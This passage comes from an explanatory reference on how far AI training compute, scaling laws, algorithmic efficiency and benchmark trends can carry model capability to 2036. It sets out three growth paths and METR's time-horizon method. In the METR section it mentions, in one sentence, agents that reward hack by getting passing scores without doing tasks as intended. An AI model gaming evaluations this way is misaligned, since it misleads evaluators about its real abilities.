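Events since then mostly support the objections. The article forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, while Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 projects that it will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold trend. Anthropic's lenders paid for data centres before construction started, so they did not wait for results from the previous stage. However, Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5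 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The longest lead times in the table are for new chip factories, and the projects of 2026 provide little evidence about those.

### The rising share of all chips

Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, and this can continue only while they use a small share of that supply. In 2025 a leading run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was under way, according to Epoch AI. If runs grow fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, in line with sales of compute, that share doubles every year. It reaches 10% after two years, 40% after four and 100% after a little more than five.

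A developer would reach a limit well before its largest training run used 100% of all chips, since competitors also buy chips and each company needs some of its own to serve users. The 2024 forecast put that limit at 26%, with a range of 16% to 40%. Starting from 2.5% in 2025, the largest run's share would reach 26% around early 2029. If capacity instead tripled every year, as it did in 2025, reaching 26% would take about a year longer. If no one has yet trained a model much larger than Grok 4, the share has fallen since 2025, which also leaves more room for growth.

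The same problem affects the developers' total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could keep quadrupling only if the world's did too. Even with cheaper chips, this would require annual investment to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

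High demand could push chipmakers to expand faster, but growth would then depend again on the physical limits on supply and on who pays for the expansion.

### Three paths from December 2026

The following paths are this reference's own arithmetic, not published forecasts. Each gives the size of the largest training run relative to December 2026.

| Path | Growth per year | December 2028 | December 2030 | December 2036 |
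|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5x for ten years | 25x | 625x | about 10 million x |
| Slowing | 5x for two years, then 2.5x for eight | 25x | about 160x | about 38,000x |
| Flat-spending | 2.5x for two years, then 1.5x for eight | about 6x | 14x | about 160x |

The steady path extends the trend since 2020. On the slowing path, training runs grow faster than the chip supply for two more years, then at the same rate. The two-year timing is a judgment. By then, the largest run would use about 10% of all chips. Developers could still raise that share somewhat, but they could no longer count on making runs longer, and their chip orders would be large enough to require new factories.

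On the flat-spending path, training runs spend two years growing only as fast as the amount of compute sold. Announced budgets and orders cover roughly that period. Spending then stops rising, and the remaining growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI measures chip performance per dollar in constant 2025 dollars, so spending on this path is flat after adjusting for inflation.

Starting from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, these multiples put the steady path at about 5 × 10^33 FLOP in 2036, the slowing path at 2 × 10^31 and the flat-spending path at 8 × 10^28. If an undisclosed run has kept to the fivefold trend since mid-2025, all three figures should be ten times higher. The steady path ends about 50 times above the top of the 2024 forecast's range for communication delay, and also above its range for data. The slowing path ends inside both ranges. With Grok 4 as the starting point, the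 flat-spending path would still be below the run that Epoch AI considered feasible for 2030 when it ends in 2036.

Facilities already under construction are enough for the first two years of any of these paths from Grok 4's level. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, or 23 times Grok 4's training compute. This is close to the 25-fold growth that the two faster paths require by December 2028, though Meta could still use the capacity for something other than such a training run.

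### Whether the world could pay

Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, and training costs 3.5-fold. At that rate, the cost of a run would grow about 276,000-fold in ten years. If a run cost $1 billion in December 2026, a run would cost about $12 billion two years later, $150 billion in 2030 and $276 trillion in 2036. Epoch AI describes AI investment of nearly $1 trillion a year as almost 1% of world output, so world output is a little over $100 trillion a year, less than half the cost of the 2036 run. Even starting from Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million, a run would cost $135 trillion after ten years.

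Growth in electricity use could not plausibly continue to 2036 either. The 2025 report projects that power for the largest run will grow 2.1-fold a year, to about 10 GW in 2030. Six more years at that rate would bring it to roughly 860 GW, nearly twice the average output of all US power plants in 2023.

The steady path could hold until 2036 only if the price of computation fell much faster than it has recently, or if the world became much richer. Suppose the largest run could cost at most $1 trillion, about 1% of today's world output. Compute per dollar would then have to improve 10,000-fold in ten years, or 2.5-fold a year, compared with 1.49-fold a year recently. Epoch AI cites theoretical work that finds AI hardware could improve at least another 50-fold. Compute per dollar would improve by about that much in a decade even at the recent rate, so a 10,000-fold gain would probably require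 a different kind of hardware.

If chips improve only at the recent rate, world output would have to grow about 250-fold, or roughly 74% a year, for a $276 trillion run to cost 1% of it. Epoch AI points out that standard economic models predict that growth would accelerate at least tenfold if AI replaced most human labour. It also notes that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investors would have reason to spend trillions on a system that could do their work. But on this reasoning AI has to transform the economy before the economy can pay for the later part of the steady path, so forecasters who use that path to predict the transformation are assuming part of their conclusion.

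The slowing path is much cheaper, but it would also be hard to fund. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending has to rise about 1.7-fold a year. From nearly $1 trillion in 2026, it would exceed $10 trillion in 2031, around a tenth of world output. Developers could spend less by using more of the world's chips for a single, longer run. If the largest run's share rose from 2.5% to 40% and its length from two months to 8.6, annual spending would need to rise only about tenfold by 2036, to around $10 trillion. That is conceivable if AI earns trillions of dollars, but few competing developers would accept one company using 40% of all chips for most of a year. Unless economic growth accelerates greatly, an outcome between the slowing and flat-spending paths is easier to justify than either of the two faster paths.

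Growth could also fall below the flat-spending path. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so performance per dollar might improve more slowly once sales stop growing. If it improved 1.35-fold a year after 2028, the path would end at about 70 times today's level instead of 160. None of the three paths includes a war, a deep recession or regulation that restricts large training runs, which Epoch AI lists as events that could upset the investment trend.

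## How compute and better algorithms improve a model

To forecast how much the compute on any of the three paths would improve a model, we need to know how far it lowers the model's error in predicting text and how much useful skill comes with the lower error. Researchers have measured the fall in error quite carefully, but the evidence linking lower error to skill is much weaker.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

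Researchers measure a model's error on text it has not seen. They record the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 14% would have an error of about 1.97.

Kaplan and colleagues, who found in 2020 that this error falls smoothly with compute, also advised developers with larger budgets to enlarge the model faster than the dataset. That advice was wrong. As Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), later researchers traced the mistake to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters and a poorly chosen training schedule. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that a developer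 who doubles the size of the model should also double the data, and they fitted a formula for the error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data, and together they make up the reducible error, *L* − *E*. *A* and *B* set how large these two errors are, and *α* and *β* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

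Training compute *C* is about 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. The error is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. With that balance, *N* grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), *D* grows in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)), and the reducible error shrinks in proportion to

C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Hoffmann and colleagues' values, *α* = 0.339 and *β* = 0.285, give an exponent of about 0.155. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30% (10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70).

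In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues after reconstructing the data from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained their own 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 20 tokens per parameter. Its error margins were also so narrow that the team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. One of the original authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before finding the best values. The refit gives *α* = 0.348 and *β* = 0.366, which agrees with 20 tokens per parameter and raises the exponent to about 0.178.

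| Growth in compute | Reducible error left, original fit | Reducible error left, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 160x (flat-spending path) | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 38,000x (slowing path) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 10 million x (steady path) | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Most of the total error is irreducible, so these fractions correspond to small changes in the total. According to the refit, a model with Chinchilla's size and data has an error of 1.97, of which 1.82 is *E* and only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total by less than 3%. The formula doesn't show whether a reduction of that size would be useful to a chemist.

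The table also assumes that developers can keep enlarging the dataset, by about 200-fold on the slowing path. If the data stopped growing, adding parameters without limit could remove only about half of the reducible error. The extrapolation is also very long, because the largest run in the fit used at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP and even the flat-spending path ends more than a million times higher.

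*Skaling* (2026) tests how well the formula extrapolates over shorter distances. On one large set of training runs, the formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in error. But when it predicts the error of models larger than those it was fitted to, its mistakes are about three times as large as those of a newer formula that lets size and data interact. For the most distant predictions on the same runs, the two formulas are about equally accurate. The general downward trend in error is therefore much more reliable than any particular figure for 2036.

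### From lower error to useful skill

In 2023 Epoch AI tried to infer research ability directly from prediction error. A lower reducible error makes a model's text harder to tell from a person's. Epoch AI argued that if expert judges could not tell a model's scientific writing from real work over the length of a manuscript, the model could probably do that work. It calculated the error from the scaling law but had to poll its own staff for the other inputs. Their 80% range for the length of text that would have to pass as real was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. They also estimated that a human judge needs about 10 to 290 times as much text as an ideal statistical judge to tell the difference. Because these ranges are so wide, the precision of the scaling law hardly affects the result.

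Most forecasters use benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such curves to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A gain in capability that lifts a score from 50% to 73% would lift a score of 2% only to about 5%, and a score of 98% only to about 99%. Slow progress on a benchmark may therefore mean only that the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable.

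Combining many benchmarks gives a longer scale, and Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. They estimated that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, based on three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way. The figure is uncertain, since the estimates for the three generations range from about 0.28 to 0.46 points. On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so 0.39 points is a little over a third of the gap between them.

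The flat lower end of the curve is a bigger problem for long forecasts. Epoch AI notes that while models perform no better than chance on a task, it is hard to tell how much more compute they need before they start to improve. Once a skill shows some progress, further improvement is usually predictable. A forecaster can therefore extend existing trends but may miss skills that have not appeared yet. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

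Compute also predicts performance much better among models built with the same methods. Across many different models, it explains less than half of the variation in scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions (R² = 0.45). The rest comes from differences in data, design and later training, as well as noise. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) looked only within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, compute explained about 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. However, the curve levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill et al. suspect this is because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same data, and adjusting for it improved the fit.

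### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. Developers quickly increased the compute they used for this stage of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 chip-hours studying what developers get for it. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The share of correct answers followed another S-curve:

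R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

*R₀* is the share of correct answers at the start and *R_max* is the ceiling. *C_mid* is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *b* sets the steepness of the curve. If *b* were 1, ten times *C_mid* would give 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times would give 99%, so compute beyond that would add almost nothing.

The ceiling is specific to a model, dataset and training method, and developers can raise it. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Some methods that did best with little compute fell behind with more, so a developer who relied only on small tests could choose the wrong method.

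The curves predicted longer runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted its results at 100,000. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000. These predictions covered only a twofold or threefold increase, on mathematics problems like those in the training data, so they offer little help in predicting the effect of a tenfold increase, let alone in making a forecast for 2036. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of such predictions varies with the training data and the subject tested.

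Cheng and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more consistently. They compared models before and after training, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. In mathematics, the trained models usually succeeded more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts, which suggests that they tried a narrower range of approaches. On BoxNet, a task at which the original model rarely succeeded, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

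The evidence from the solutions is also mixed. Over 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model might have found some of those strategies with more attempts, so this doesn't prove that training created them.

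Transfer to other subjects was erratic. Training on the same mathematics problems changed the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. This is a serious limitation for research, where few questions have answers that a program can check. More compute for reinforcement learning should reliably improve the skills that developers can test automatically, but nobody has a comparable scaling law for other skills.

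### Longer reasoning at inference

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of long chains of reasoning, so developers can then apply more compute to each answer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from this inference compute with the gains from reinforcement learning compute, using OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The chart for o3 shows a similar rise, from 26% to 88%, over a 10,000-fold increase.

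Ord combines these slopes with older work on games and language models to make an educated guess at how the three uses of compute compare. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would improve a model about as much as 1,000 times more compute for inference or a million times more for reinforcement learning.

Scaling up reinforcement learning nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because developers had started with so little of it. If o1's total training compute was 1.01 times its pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the total to only 1.1 times pretraining compute. Once the two stages use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. An xAI chart suggests that Grok 4 had already reached that point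 in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more cheap jumps, after which most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money at every use.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but challenges the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its original chart, and the slopes are estimated from only a few data points. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, performance improved more than twice as fast with compute under the best method as under a common older one, though the experiments were much smaller in scale than the training of o1 or o3.

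Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of any given result falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to solve 27% of FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that smaller, cheaper models may look better on benchmarks than they are in ordinary use.

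The two positions are closer than they appear, because Ord describes the cost of reaching a new level of performance and Epoch AI describes the cost of reaching it again later. For scientists, that would mean the hardest problems a model can solve are expensive at first, but problems of the same kind become routine within a few years. Neither Ord nor Epoch AI has good data on how much further performance can improve with longer reasoning. Ord notes that on some combinations of model and benchmark, performance levels off below 80% no matter how long the model works.

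### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers also get more from each operation. Suppose an old method reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, and a new method reaches the same level with *C*/*f*. The efficiency gain is then *f*, and

effective compute = *f* × *C*

"Algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name for the growth of *f*, because better training data count as well as better algorithms.

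In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7-fold progress a year, which people usually round to three. The interval corresponds to the range of two to six times a year that Bengio and colleagues cite. After an update to the data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

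Other researchers have estimated the rate from different evidence. Ho and colleagues used their combined benchmark scale, and Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate based on the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a fixed GPQA score with openly available models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

| Estimate | Progress per year | Range |
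|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | about 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Prices, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2x | 1.5x–6.8x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 2x–40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including later training stages | 10x | 2x–50x |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three independent sources closely agree that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. One of the three is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which makes the agreement less convincing. Comparing released models is also a poor way to measure the rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Comparisons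 over longer periods give more plausible rates, but they still depend on outsiders' estimates of compute and on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time.

Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the measurement of efficiency gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. That is a thirtyfold gain, but it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

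The exact rate of algorithmic progress matters a great deal over ten years because it compounds. Threefold progress a year becomes about 59,000-fold. On the flat-spending path, that would raise effective compute more than 9 million-fold, almost as much as raw compute grows on the steady path. If algorithms improve independently of compute, slower growth in compute will delay better models only moderately. But if algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, it will slow down too.

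### Where the efficiency gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found for the period 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without a series of improvements, such as better optimisers and ways of encoding word order. Most of these improved efficiency less than twofold. Combining them all, including the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer used in modern language models, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

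They suggest this is because a few inventions improve efficiency more at larger scales. When they trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the transformers' error fell faster. The efficiency gain from the transformer therefore varies with scale, so *f* depends on *C*. Extrapolating their measurements to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Source | Efficiency gain |
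|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352x |
| Switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of size and data | 3.7x |
| Other improvements | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total corresponds to 2.1-fold progress a year, compared with 2.8-fold a year for the 22,000-fold gain. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount of compute by today's standards, the whole decade's gain might be only 20-fold.

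Measured progress in efficiency also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. If a series of mixture-of-experts transformers is trained with ever more compute, their efficiency compared with LSTMs appears to grow by 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything new. Compared with ordinary transformers, they stay twice as efficient throughout, so there is no yearly progress.

The study's main weakness is that its experiments were small. They used less than about 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the conclusions about leading models depend on extrapolating across roughly five orders of magnitude. Better settings for large LSTMs might also narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues left out reinforcement learning and took their figures for better data from other people's work.

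Better data may well account for most of what is called algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but also sees signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer methods 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is a third of the gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

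This experiment was also small, which could distort the result in either direction. Small models benefit a lot from careful filtering, while large ones can make use of more text of mediocre quality. Patel and Han also point out that many inventions score poorly in their test because they make larger runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable, rather than saving compute. Most of the datasets were selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve the filtering of that archive only so far.

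Whitfill and colleagues formally model the dependence on compute. They assume that researchers need compute for experiments to find better algorithms, and that ideas get harder to find over time. In the long run, the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then a fixed multiple of that of experiment compute. Suppose algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while experiment compute grew fivefold, and that experiment compute keeps growing in step with the largest runs. On the flat-spending path, algorithms would then improve about 32-fold over the decade, instead of the 59,000-fold that continued tripling would give. Effective compute would rise about 5,000-fold instead of 9 million-fold.

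That model is an extreme case because it assumes the number and quality of researchers don't matter. As evidence on the other side, Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explain that improvement more easily than scale does. Still, a forecast that slows compute growth but keeps algorithmic progress at its historical rate is probably too optimistic, because some of that progress came from using more compute on the same few inventions.

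### Whether scaling has hit a wall

In autumn 2024, news outlets reported that scaling was dead because developers were getting too little from larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a useful test of that claim because it was one of the first models known to have used more training compute than GPT-4. According to Transformer, many people found it disappointing.

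Some people who say AI has hit a wall mean that the scaling laws have failed, so that more compute no longer reduces the error in predicting text as much as expected. In 2025, Epoch AI found little public evidence of this. That is only mildly reassuring, because leading developers rarely publish these errors for their largest models.

Others accept that the error still falls but think useful performance no longer improves with it. GPT-4.5 does not fit this claim well. It scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, on GPQA and 26 points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Across many models, scores on these tests had been rising by 14 and 19 points respectively for each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5's gains therefore match the trend for roughly 25 times the compute, and Epoch AI judged them consistent with expectations. The trend probably overstates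 the effect of compute alone, because newer models tend to have better methods as well as more compute.

GPT-4.5 looked poor mainly next to a cheaper alternative. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it scores 2.09, which is 0.32 points above GPT-4o's 1.77. OpenAI had already introduced o1, which scores 2.28 at its high reasoning setting. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 0.51 points in o1 and 0.88 in GPT-5, both more than the 0.32 points gained from the larger pretraining run.

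This success led some to claim that inference has replaced training as the way to use more compute. Epoch AI expects developers to expand both, because a better-trained model achieves more with the same amount of reasoning. SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to the later training stages alone, but says that pretraining had stalled because of problems the company has since fixed.

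The best-supported claim is that scaling keeps getting harder, partly because of money, power and chips, and partly because the scaling law has diminishing returns. Starting from Chinchilla's size, the refit predicts that the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by 0.053, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023. At constant prices, each increase costs about ten times as much as the one before. Developers have made steady progress on benchmarks by increasing compute exponentially and finding better methods, so slower growth in compute would slow progress even if every scaling law held exactly.

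## Capability trends, and what slower compute growth would do to them

How much progress would slow depends on how fast models are improving now and how much of that improvement comes from compute. Forecasters mostly measure the overall rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The ECI covers more subjects, but a time horizon is easier to relate to work because it is expressed in human working time.

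### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks become too easy within months or years of their release, so no single one can track progress for long. The ECI combines benchmarks using the S-curve method of Ho and colleagues, which estimates the capabilities of all models and the difficulties of all benchmarks together. Suppose one model has scores on an easy benchmark and a middling one, and another model has scores on the middling benchmark and a hard one. Because both models have scores on the middling benchmark, the method can place both models and all three benchmarks on one scale.

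The fit leaves the zero and the unit of the scale open. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The points still have a definite meaning within the model. If a model scores *p* on a benchmark, the S-curve implies

p / (1 − p) = e^(s(c − d))

Each extra point of capability *c* therefore multiplies the odds of success on that benchmark by the same factor, so a steady yearly gain in the ECI makes the odds grow exponentially.

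| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | reference point |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | reference point |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. The uncertainty interval for Claude Fable 5's score is as wide as five months of progress at the faster rate. Small gaps between two models therefore mean little, but the gain over several years is much larger than the error.

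By a rough calculation, growth in training compute directly accounts for about 6 ECI points a year of the trend, and the other 8 would come from better methods and longer reasoning. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute adds 0.39 points on their original scale. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart on that scale and 23.8 apart on the ECI, so 0.39 points corresponds to about 9 ECI points, and fivefold annual growth in compute to about 6. The conversion can't be exact, because it would also attribute all the progress of non-reasoning models to compute and leave none for better methods.

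### Whether progress has accelerated

The step from 6 to 14 points compares two kinds of model that developers were releasing side by side for several months. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, based on the best score from any kind of model, put the speed-up in ECI growth at 90% in April 2024. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the change more carefully on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML V2. It compares eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. This penalises curves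 that match the past well only because they are flexible.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, fit the data best overall. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. This uncertainty matters more for a forecast to 2036 than the acceleration itself, because the straight lines imply a single change of pace, while the curves imply that the pace will keep rising. Comparing their predictions over six months hardly helps to distinguish them.

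WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. Still, the result fits Epoch AI's concern that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, and that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

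### How METR measures time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the time horizon to express a model's ability in human terms. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates.

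An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR checks the runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and fits a logistic curve to the results. In terms of task length *t*, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* × 4^(−1/*b*). If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If *b* is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth. A model's two horizons can therefore be far apart when its success rate declines slowly with length.

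A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The model has about an even chance of success on average across tasks of that length, but its chance varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

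The human times come from people who are new to the task. Someone who already knows a project might do the same work much faster, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor. A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Estimates of the doubling time

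*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grown 3.3-fold a year. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

Later estimates show faster growth. In January 2026, METR (2026) extended its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest figure, 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. It is a second-hand report that cites The Information on METR's November update. According to the same report, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

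The estimated growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would change if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

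Multiplying task length by the same factor may also require very different gains in ability, depending on the starting length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some past growth in horizons probably reflects models crossing this range. Outside it, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the result does not imply that growth must now stop.

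### Why the newest models are hard to measure

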